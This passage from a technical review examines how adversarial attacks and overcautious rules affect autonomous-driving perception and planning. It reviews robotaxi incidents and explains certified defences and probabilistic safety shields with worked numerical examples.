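At stop signs, Apollo let road users go in order of arrival, but it could count a bicycle parked beside the road as part of the queue. Because the bicycle never moved, the car waited indefinitely. In another case, the planner gave up a necessary lane change because a vehicle was following in the same lane. Most of the flaws came from overcautious distances and checks like these, though one appears to have been an ordinary programming error.

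Wan and colleagues then tested three of the flaws in simulation with the complete driving systems, including perception. In one test, Autoware stopped on a clear road because of cardboard boxes beside the road and was still stopped half an hour later.

The researchers confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still in version 6.0, the latest at the time, but the study doesn't show whether current planners have them. It does show that protecting the detector is not enough, because an attacker who wants to stop a car may not need to falsify any predicate if the rules respond badly to a true one.

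### Cones, roadblocks and robotaxis

Wan and colleagues had in mind a video of a Waymo robotaxi stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but they had no official account of the cause.

In 2023, members of an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise cars, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The car would switch on its flashing lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times within a few months.

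The protests peaked in July, in what Fortune (2023) called the "Week of Cone". A reporter from Mission Local saw the group stop one car from each company in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The activists said company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Shortly after that week, California regulators voted three to one to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

Neither company told KQED why a cone had this effect. Ziwen Wan, first author on *Too Afraid to Drive*, said that developers make such software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. This is plausible, but Wan had studied open-source systems, not the cars in San Francisco. A cone on the bonnet might also block a sensor's view, and stopping would then be a reasonable response to missing information.

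Reports from Denver in late 2026 leave the same question open. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who stopped Waymo cars with his own car, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. Tangermann gives two explanations for the cones' effect, first that the cars are programmed to treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, and later that the cones obstruct their cameras. Under the first explanation, a rule responds to a correctly detected object, while under the second, the detector lacks the data it needs. Police linked the man to about 30 egg attacks since September, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, but it is unclear how many involved cones.

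Robotaxis have also driven on when they should have stopped. In 2025, a Waymo drove into an active police standoff in Los Angeles, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Drives Into Police Standoff and Faces Community Backlash* (2025). The following year, a passenger in California said his Waymo "went through the cones" into a motorway construction zone and then sped up, Johns reported in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

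In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed motorway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan also reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had banned the cars from its motorways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock.

None of these reports describes a spoofed sensor or an adversarial perturbation, and none includes the logs needed to tell whether the detector, the map or the planner was at fault. Sometimes the type of failure is also unclear. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos that ignored a green light. The cars might have failed to detect the light, detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or correctly detected something harmless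 and stopped for it. Better detection could fix the first two faults, but the third would require changing the rules.

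## What can be proved about the detectors?

Most of the defences described so far, including Sinha and colleagues' adversarial training, are supported only by test results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that most such defences later failed against stronger attackers.

A certificate replaces the list of known attacks with a proof about every change up to a stated size:

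if cert(x) = 1, then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the detector, x the image and r the certified radius. The proof covers all attacks that stay within r, including those nobody has invented yet. But if a method fails to certify an image, there may still be no attack that works on it.

Some methods produce certificates by tracing the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. They need the network's parameters, and Cohen and colleagues found that none had worked on networks large enough for realistic photographs. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box.

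### Randomised smoothing for one predicate

Suppose a detector has to decide whether `obstacle_ahead` is true. As in the tests with flipped concepts, randomised smoothing takes a vote among many altered copies of the input. Here each copy is the camera image with fresh random noise added to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the image has a Euclidean length below

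R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If the noise level is 0.5 and the detector answers "true" on 90% of noisy copies and "false" on 10%, then

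R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof uses the worst case among all detectors that answer "true" on 90% of the copies, which is the detector whose share of "true" answers falls fastest as the image changes. For that detector, a change of length d reduces the share to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The share is 75% at d = 0.3, 61% at d = 0.5 and 50% at d = 0.64. Any real detector that also starts at 90% keeps at least this share.

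Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves one by also assuming a limit on how sharply the detector's output can change.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 could alter one value by 64% of its range or 100 values by 6.4% each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. The attackers in Sarvestani and colleagues' traffic-sign tests could change every value by 8 steps, which in an image of this size would be a change of length 12, too large for the certificate to cover.

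At σ = 0.5, the noise added to the same image has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius. The detector therefore has to be trained on noisy images, and it loses accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3.

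### Confidence and running cost

In practice, the exact probability is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. The table shows the radius when exactly 90% of the sampled copies produce "true". The chance that the stated radius is too large is at most 0.1%.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the probability of "true" | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
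| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

A larger sample can't raise the radius much beyond this. Even if every copy produces "true", 1,000 copies certify a radius of only 1.23 at this noise level, and 100,000 copies about 1.91.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image on 2019 hardware. A car at 30 mph travels almost 1.5 kilometres in that time. Taking a vote among 100 copies without computing a radius took only 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. A controller that counts "unknown" as false would treat an abstention on `obstacle_ahead` as a clear road.

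Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, say the full method usually takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image, and they propose a faster substitute. They run the full method on a few hundred sample images and use the results to set a threshold for a quick check. A new image then needs 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one for the check. At a radius of 0.14, the quick check approved 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for the full method. At 0.5, it approved 29%, compared with 55%.

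The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future images will both have their label changed by an attacker and pass the check, but the proof doesn't cover any particular image. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can be higher in rare classes, and they assume that the attacker doesn't influence which scenes occur. An attacker who waits for an unusual scene, such as a pedestrian in fog, violates that assumption. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the check for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing datasets.

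### Certificates against patches

A sticker can change a small area of an image by any amount, so a certified radius of 0.64 does not protect against it. For example, turning 2% of a 384 × 384 colour image from black to white is a change of length 94. Certificates against patches therefore limit the area of the change but not its strength.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) provides such a certificate for detectors that report several labels at once. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem, as a symbolic program does with its predicates. It protects each label with PatchCleanser, an earlier defence for classifiers that choose a single label.

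PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. It tries each mask in turn and accepts the answer if it is the same under every mask. If one mask leads to a different answer, PatchCleanser leaves that mask in place and adds each of the others. If the answer stays the same throughout, the first mask has probably hidden the patch, so PatchCleanser accepts the new answer. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

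PatchCleanser certifies a label on a clean test image by checking that the detector outputs the right label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 different masked images to check. If the detector is right on all of them, no single patch within the size limit can make PatchCleanser output a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch leaves an image that has already been checked.

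The table gives average precision, out of 100, for patches covering up to 2% of the image. Average precision reflects both missed and false detections.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | PatchDEMUX, no attack | Certified, labels treated separately | Certified, using the patch's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (80 kinds of object) | 91.1 | 85.3 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| PASCAL VOC (20 kinds of object) | 96.1 | 92.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

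The last column uses the fact that a patch can't be in two places at once. Suppose a patch could hide the traffic light only when placed at the top of the image and the pedestrian only when placed at the bottom. Separate certificates would fail for both labels, but a single patch can falsify only one label, so at least one stays correct.

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack, but its guarantee is much weaker when it has to find most of the objects, as a driving system would need. To guarantee finding 75% of the objects in MS-COCO, the detector has to report so many that only 26% of its reports are guaranteed to be real objects (its certified precision). The true worst case may be milder, because the calculation lets the attacker put the patch in one place to hide objects and in another to create false ones.

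Jacob and colleagues think small objects are part of the problem, since a mask can cover them completely. A mask could also cover a distant pedestrian. Larger patches weaken the guarantee too. Without special training for masked images, the certified score was 51 for patches covering 0.5% of the image, 38 for 2%, 20 for 8% and 6 for 32%. When a car halves its distance to a sign, a sticker on the sign covers four times as much of the image, so a certificate that applies at 40 metres may not apply at 20.

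PatchDEMUX typically took 5.7 seconds per image with 36 masks, compared with 0.03 seconds for the undefended detector. A car at 30 mph travels 76 metres in 5.7 seconds. Using four masks cut the time to 0.3 seconds but noticeably weakened the guarantee. Handling 80 labels took only about four times as long as handling one, because all the labels can share the same masked images.

PatchDEMUX's certification also needs the correct labels, so developers can use it to evaluate a detector but a car can't use it on the road. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that replacing the correct label with the detector's own answer doesn't solve the problem for masking defences that choose a single label. If a patch has changed the detector's answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer. The answers then differ, so the method can't certify the image. The defence may still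 recover the right label, but the user gets no proof of it.

MRCert solves this by combining up to four masks and using different tests for clean and patched images. Its certified accuracy was 35.1% on patched ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, while an earlier defence, PatchCURE, failed completely. The proof assumes that the received image is either clean or contains one patch within the size limit.

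Another approach is to guarantee an alarm instead of a correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. If a car stops at every alarm, the guarantee would prevent a patch from hiding a pedestrian, but an attacker could also stop the car by triggering alarms.

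### Why separate certificates don't add up

The driving task that Corallo and colleagues attacked has 21 predicates. If a developer reports that each predicate has a certificate on 95% of test images, the share of images on which all 21 have one could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

If each of 21 predicates is certified on 95% of images, the share of images on which all 21 are certified can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the same images cause all the failures, and 0% if 20 of the predicates each fail on a different 5% of images, because those failures cover every image. If the failures were independent, the share would be 0.95²¹, or about 34%, but predicates computed from the same image are unlikely to fail independently. To guarantee 95% for all 21 without knowing how the failures overlap, the developer would need to certify each predicate on at least 99.76% of images. It is simpler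 to count the images on which all 21 are certified and report that number.

If all 21 predicates have certificates on the same image, the guarantees all hold at once up to the smallest of the 21 radii. Each radius has its own small chance of being wrong, however, and these chances add up. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) handles this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the labels. For an overall error of 0.1%, the limit for each of the 21 predicates is about 0.005%. With 100,000 copies, this stricter limit barely changes the radius in the worked example, which stays at about 0.63.

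MultiGuard, the first certified defence for detectors with several labels, applies randomised smoothing to the whole set of labels. The detector reports the k labels that appear most often on the noisy copies, and the proof guarantees that at least e of the correct labels stay among them. On PASCAL VOC, with three reported labels and changes of length up to 0.5, MultiGuard guaranteed 66.4% of the correct labels, compared with 51.6% when each label was certified separately. Jia and colleagues explain the gap by noting that it is easier to push one particular label off the list than two at once.

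But MultiGuard's guarantee doesn't specify which labels will survive, and a rule needs guarantees for particular predicates. If the correct labels are `green_light` and `obstacle_ahead`, a guarantee that at least one remains on the list still allows the detector to omit `obstacle_ahead`, the error that makes the car with one rule drive into a pedestrian.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) shows why certifying outputs jointly can guarantee more correct outputs than certifying each one separately, because the attacker has to falsify them all with a single altered image. Suppose falsifying the traffic light predicate takes a change of length 0.4 in the top half of the image, and hiding the pedestrian takes a change of length 0.4 in the bottom half. Doing both takes a change of length √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57.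 An attacker limited to 0.5 can do either but not both. Separate certificates would guarantee neither predicate, whereas a joint certificate would guarantee that at least one stays correct.

A joint certificate requires knowing which part of the image each output depends on. If the developer knows only the 21 radii, the joint guarantee is no better than the count, because a single change might break several predicates at once. Schuchardt and colleagues get this information by adding less noise to the parts of the image that matter most for an output and more noise elsewhere. They tested the method on labelling image pixels and graph nodes, not on predicates for a controller.

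### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A detector that always reports "no obstacle" would get a certificate for every image, and the detector that swapped pedestrians and red lights could too. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' results, the full smoothing method with a radius of 0.14 certified 70% of ImageNet images, but only 56% had both a certificate and the correct label. One certificate in five was therefore for a wrong answer. With a larger network and a radius of 0.25, the proportion was three in ten.

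Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that an image may already be under attack when the detector receives it. If the attack has moved the image far enough into the wrong class, the detector's wrong answer can get a certificate too. They argue that certificates may therefore create a false sense of security, and that an attacker who can read them learns where to search for changes that fool the detector.

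Certificates still have some value despite this criticism. If the attacker stayed within r of the original image, a certificate of radius r on the received image proves that the detector would have given the same answer to the original. An attack that stays within r and changes the detector's answer therefore can't get such a certificate. But the car can't check whether the attacker stayed within r, because it never sees the original, so someone has to justify that limit by explaining what the attacker can and can't do.

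Such a limit may be reasonable for an attacker who alters stored pixel values, if people are going to look at the images, but it is harder to justify for physical attacks. Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which can change many pixel values a lot while leaving the scene recognisable. The concept-flip certificates of Zhang and colleagues don't cover these changes either, since they apply to switches inside an image generator.

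Spoofing a sensor can change the input by far more than the limit. If a pulsed light darkened a uniformly grey 224 × 224 image from 0.5 to 0.1, the change would have a length of 155, more than 200 times the radius in the worked example. A certificate for camera images also does not limit the false points that an attacker can add to a LiDAR scan. Nor would it limit changes to a stereo camera's depth measurements if the proof covered only the network that labels the objects.

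An attack that uses a misleading real object may not alter the image. If someone puts a life-size cardboard figure beside the road, the camera records it accurately, and a certificate could prove that the detector will keep reporting a pedestrian under every small change to the image.

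## What can be proved about the whole system?

A controller can choose the right action even if some of its predicates are slightly wrong, so a proof about the action doesn't always need a certificate for every predicate. Suppose the car with one rule approaches a green light while a pedestrian is in the road, and an attacker may alter the camera image within a stated limit. A proof about the detector shows that no such change can push the probability of `green_light` outside the range 0.90 to 0.99, or that of `obstacle_ahead` outside 0.70 to 0.95. If the program treats the two as independent, then

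lowest P(go) = 0.90 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045

highest P(go) = 0.99 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.297

The car goes only if P(go) exceeds 0.5, so it stops for every image within the limit. It would stop even if the two predicates depended on each other, because P(go) can't exceed the probability of a clear road, which is at most 0.30.

Looser bounds can make the proof fail. If the lower limit for `obstacle_ahead` were 0.40, the highest P(go) would be 0.594. An attack might still be impossible, because a single image might not be able to push both probabilities to their extremes, but the calculation couldn't rule out an attack.

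### Carrying bounds through a network and a program

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) automates this calculation, starting from the pixels. If each pixel value may change by up to ε, it lies in an interval. Interval bound propagation uses these intervals to calculate an interval for every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the predicates' probabilities. For example, if a unit outputs 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its interval is 0.5 to 1.1.

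To continue through the logic, the researchers first compile the rules into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies. Their driving example has two rules: the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either accelerate or brake but never both. One network detects the light and the other car, and a second network selects the action. The circuit computes

P(rules satisfied) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

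Take probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front. The probability that the controller either brakes, or accelerates with no red light and no car in front, is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Existing verification tools can treat the circuit as a few more layers of the network.

Finding the exact limits of the circuit's output is hard. If all the probabilities but one are fixed, the output changes linearly with that one, so the output's extremes lie at the ends of that probability's interval. In the worst case, a solver has to try every combination of ends. The car with one rule has four combinations, but the 21 predicates in Corallo and colleagues' driving task have about two million. Without the compiled circuit, the solver also has to add up, for each combination, the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy the rules.

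Manginas and colleagues show that the whole task is NP^#P-hard. The "NP" refers to the search among combinations, and the "#P" to the counting problem for each combination. Compiling the rules does the hard counting once, in advance, but every new image still requires a search.

Their method, a relaxation, skips the search and passes the intervals straight through the circuit. This is less precise, because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same probability as if they could vary independently. For example, 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) always equals 0.5, but if p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, as if p and 1 − p could both be 0.6. The computed range always contains the true one, so every proof is valid, but the method can't prove robustness for some images that no attack could affect.

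The researchers measured how much precision the relaxation loses when adding handwritten digits by comparing it with a method that uses intervals for the network but finds exact limits for the logic. The table shows the share of examples that each method proved robust when every pixel value could change by up to 0.001.

| Digits added | Exact limits for the logic | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
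| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The relaxation lost little precision and was much faster than the exact method. For changes of up to 0.01, the exact method didn't finish any example with five or six digits in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the relaxation used one. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

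Manginas and colleagues then applied the method to the driving rules, using real dashcam images and two six-layer networks. They counted an image as robust if the probability that the rules were satisfied stayed above 0.5.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each proof took about 0.09 seconds, fast enough for some uses on the road. But the proofs cover only tiny pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest edit an attacker can make to an ordinary 8-bit image is one brightness step, about 0.004, which is four times the largest change in the table. The proofs therefore don't rule out any attack that edits such an image.

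The 0% reflects intervals that became too wide and isn't evidence that every image can be attacked. Most of the widening happens inside the networks, since the driving circuit is small. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to certify would allow much larger changes.

The property is also weaker than "the car stops at red lights". Suppose an attacker makes the first network miss a red light and the second output "accelerate". If the networks give a red light, a car in front and braking a probability of 0.01 each, P(rules satisfied) is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. The probability is high because the two networks' outputs are consistent, even though the car drives through the red light.

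### Using knowledge to gain robustness

Some of the systems described earlier use rules to check perception, such as the rule that stop signs are octagonal. Three studies tried to turn this idea into a guarantee: *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), and *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025).

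| System | What the attacker may do | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing-reasoning pipeline | make a change of limited Euclidean length to the inputs of some of the networks | for a certified image, the output stays on the correct side of 0.5 |
| COLEP | make a change of limited Euclidean length to the image | at least 90% of the reported sets of answers contain the right one |
| Robust neural probabilistic circuits | change the image within a limit to falsify one or more attributes | a limit on the average change in the output probabilities |

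The sensing-reasoning pipeline was an early attempt to prove something about the whole system. Yang, Zhao and colleagues trained 25 networks to recognise 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups, then linked them with weighted rules, such as "every gorilla is a great ape" and "no monkey is a lemur". Randomised smoothing limits how far an attacker can move each network's probability. In the earlier worked example, a change as long as the noise level σ could lower a probability of 0.9 only to 0.61. A change twice as long might lower it to 0.24, so the network alone can't guarantee its answer. The researchers proved that finding the resulting limits for the rules' output is at least as hard as computing the output itself, and developed an algorithm that finds cautious limits.

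With σ at 0.25 and changes of length up to 0.5, the rules raised the share of answers certified as correct from 20% to 76% when the attacker attacked a tenth of the networks, but only to 34% when the attacker attacked half.

The smaller share is hard to justify for a single camera, because all 25 networks classify the same picture and anyone who alters it alters every network's input. The rules also can't correct every false answer. If an attacker makes the networks mistake a gorilla for a chimpanzee, the answer "great ape" still fits, and Yang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not tell the species apart.

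The baseline hardly changes with the number of networks attacked, which suggests that it covers only attacked networks. If the figures with rules also include unattacked networks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

### Certifying a set of answers

COLEP uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers instead of a single one. The set is large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, here 90%. The developer takes images with known labels, called calibration images, and scores how poorly the model's probabilities fit each correct label. The developer then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores fall within. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is within that threshold.

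The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. An attack breaks this condition, so Kang and colleagues compute the worst score that each calibration image could get after a change of limited size, and set the threshold from those scores. The sets become larger but keep the 90% guarantee under such attacks.

Rules help by correcting the probabilities first. Suppose an attacker makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign to the main network, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. The shape network isn't fooled and gives "octagon" a probability of 0. A rule with weight w that stop signs are octagonal changes the probability of a stop sign to

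0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^w)

With the weight of 1.5 used in the experiments, the probability is 0.67, so this rule alone makes the system less confident but doesn't reverse its answer. The probability would fall below 0.5 only if the weight were above about 2.2.

Kang and colleagues tested COLEP against a collection of strong attacks that could change the input by a length of at most 0.25. They compared it with RSCP, an earlier conformal method that uses smoothing but no rules. Each cell gives the share of sets that contained the right answer, followed by the average number of answers in a set.

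| Dataset | RSCP | COLEP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kinds of road sign | 96.8%, 2.36 | 97.0%, 2.13 |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 91.0%, 3.56 | 92.3%, 2.55 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 92.3%, 5.98 | 95.2%, 4.57 |

Both methods met the 90% target, and the rules mainly made the sets smaller. The guarantee doesn't require correct rules, because the calibration step compensates for bad scores with larger sets. One of Kang and colleagues' example rules for their German road signs is wrong, as it describes speed-limit signs as square when they are round.

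A controller must decide how to act when the set contains more than one answer. If it contains both "stop sign" and "speed limit", a cautious program stops, so an attacker who can add false answers to the set can stop the car at will. The 90% is an average, like the error rate in Zargarbashi and colleagues' quick check, so the right sign may be missing from the set more often in rare conditions.

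### Correcting a false attribute

A neural probabilistic circuit first recognises attributes, such as a sign's colour and shape, and then uses a learned probability model to derive the class. Chen and Zhao prove that, on average over images, an attacker can't change the class probabilities by more than the sum of the largest possible changes in the attributes' probabilities. In the car example, if an attack can change the probability of the predicate `green_light` by at most 0.02 and that of `obstacle_ahead` by at most 0.05, then P(go) can change by at most 0.07. The limit becomes useless as predicates are added. With 21 predicates whose probabilities can each change by 0.03, it is 0.63.

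Only the upper limit is independent of the probability model, so Chen and Zhao go too far when they conclude that adding the model doesn't affect robustness. In the earlier two-sensor example, the same attack on a real obstacle's detection lowered P(brake) by 0.045 under the "either" rule and by 0.855 under the "both" rule.

Their robust version works like an error-correcting code. It counts how many attributes differ between the usual descriptions of any two classes. If the smallest such number is d, the system can tolerate

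r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down

false attributes, because the altered description is still closest to the right class. For example, suppose a no-entry sign is red, round and slashed, and every other sign differs from it in at least three attributes. If an attacker makes the network report blue instead of red, the description is still closest to a no-entry sign, so the system counts it towards that class.

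When an attack targeted one of the five digits to be added, the ordinary circuit's accuracy was below 40% and the robust version's was above 80%. But the researchers had restricted the permitted combinations so that any two with different sums differed in all five digits. In ordinary addition, changing one digit gives another valid combination with a different sum, so d is 1 and r is 0.

The same problem affects the predicates a car needs most. A green light with an obstacle and a green light without one are both ordinary scenes that differ in a single predicate. So the method can't correct a false `obstacle_ahead` unless the designer adds other predicates that change whenever `obstacle_ahead` does.

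Even then, those predicates have to fail separately. On traffic signs, where d was 3, the robust version did no better than the ordinary circuit. Attacking one attribute also corrupted others, perhaps because the network had learned to recognise white partly from the diamond shape that always appeared with it. Adversarial training reduced this effect.

The theorem comparing the two versions assumes that the attribute recogniser is randomised in a way that limits how much any permitted change can affect it. Under that assumption, the robust version has a much smaller upper bound on how much its output can change. Neither theorem certifies the answer for a particular image.

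In one of Chen and Zhao's tests, the model was perfectly stable but mostly wrong. When they set r to 5, every description counted as close to every class, so the picture had no influence on the answer. Accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack.

### Shields that use false predicates

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what its sensors measure next. Akintunde and colleagues developed a method to verify what neural-symbolic agents can bring about over several steps. The method translates the network and the control logic into one optimisation problem. Manginas and colleagues point out that exact methods of this kind don't scale to large networks and images.

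A shield offers a cheaper kind of protection by checking each action as it comes up. Traditional shields treat an action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use probabilities from a neural network instead, and reweight the controller's choices:

new P(action) = old P(action) × P(safe | action) / P(safe)

Here P(safe) is the probability that the controller's choice is safe without the shield. In their driving example, the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and the unshielded controller accelerates or brakes with equal probability, P(safe) is 0.64, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.22.

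If an attacker lowers the obstacle's probability to 0.05, accelerating appears to be 95.5% safe, and the shield leaves the probability of accelerating almost unchanged at 0.49.

Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy is always at least as safe as the original, according to the shield's own model, which includes the network's estimates of where the obstacles are. If those estimates are wrong, the theorem still holds, but the shield can make a crash more likely.

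For example, suppose a pedestrian is ahead, the left lane is free, and the controller would steer left with probability 0.8 and accelerate with probability 0.2. An attacker lowers the estimated probability of an obstacle in front to 0.05 and raises that of an obstacle on the left to 0.95. If steering into an obstacle is as dangerous as accelerating into one, the shield raises the probability of accelerating from 0.2 to 0.62.

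### Allowing for perception errors

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that accounts for the detector's mistakes. The method uses test images labeled with the true state of the world. It counts how often the detector gives each report in each state, then uses these counts to compute an interval for every error rate. For example, if a detector missed none of 1,000 obstacles, a standard 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to 0.37%.

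While the system runs, the shield tracks all beliefs about the true state that are consistent with the intervals and the reports so far. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β under every such belief.

Scarbro and Mangal give a numerical example with two states, which could stand for a clear and a blocked road. Suppose the probability that the road is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the road is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. After one report of "clear", the limits are

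lowest = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

highest = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If driving on is acceptable only when the road is clear, the shield permits it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

The method comes with a guarantee for H steps. With a chosen confidence in the intervals, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least

(β × γ)^H

where γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one step. This limit shrinks quickly. Even with γ at 1 and β at 0.95, it is only 0.36 after 20 steps, and guaranteeing 90% over the same period would take a β of about 0.995.

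Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with a simpler one that treats the measured error rates as exact. In one task, a simulated aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and in another, an agent must avoid obstacles on a grid. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action. The figures are for the values of β that led to the fewest failures.

| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
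|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, exact error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Runway, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid, exact error rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid, intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The intervals prevented failures in both tasks, but in the grid task they did so mostly by stopping the agent. The calculation was also too slow for two larger tasks, one of which had only 82 states.

### What an attacker does to the error rates

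Scarbro and Mangal also ran what they call adversarial tests, using the most harmful error rates within the intervals. On the runway, the interval shield then failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%. These tests account for unlucky calibration data, but someone attacking the detector has no reason to keep the error rates within the intervals.

Suppose an attacker makes the detector always report "clear". In the two-state example, the report now contains no information, so the probability of a clear road should stay between 0.4 and 0.6. But the shield still uses error rates that no longer hold, so it raises its lower limit to 0.54 after one report, 0.67 after two and 0.78 after three, if the road doesn't change in the meantime.

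Collecting more ordinary data doesn't help against an attacker. If the detector missed none of 100,000 obstacles, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to about 0.004%, and the shield would rely on each report even more. To allow for an attack, a designer would have to base the upper limit on certificates that cover it instead of on mistakes on unaltered images.

Conformal bounds on perception error have the same weakness. Suppose a developer compares a camera's distance readings with the true distances in 99 calibration scenes and finds that the 90th smallest error is 2 metres. If the camera reports a new obstacle at 30 metres, the true distance is between 28 and 32 metres with at least 90% probability, provided the scenes are exchangeable. The stereo-camera attack described earlier made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away. An obstacle reported at 30 metres could then be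 10 metres away, far outside the bound.

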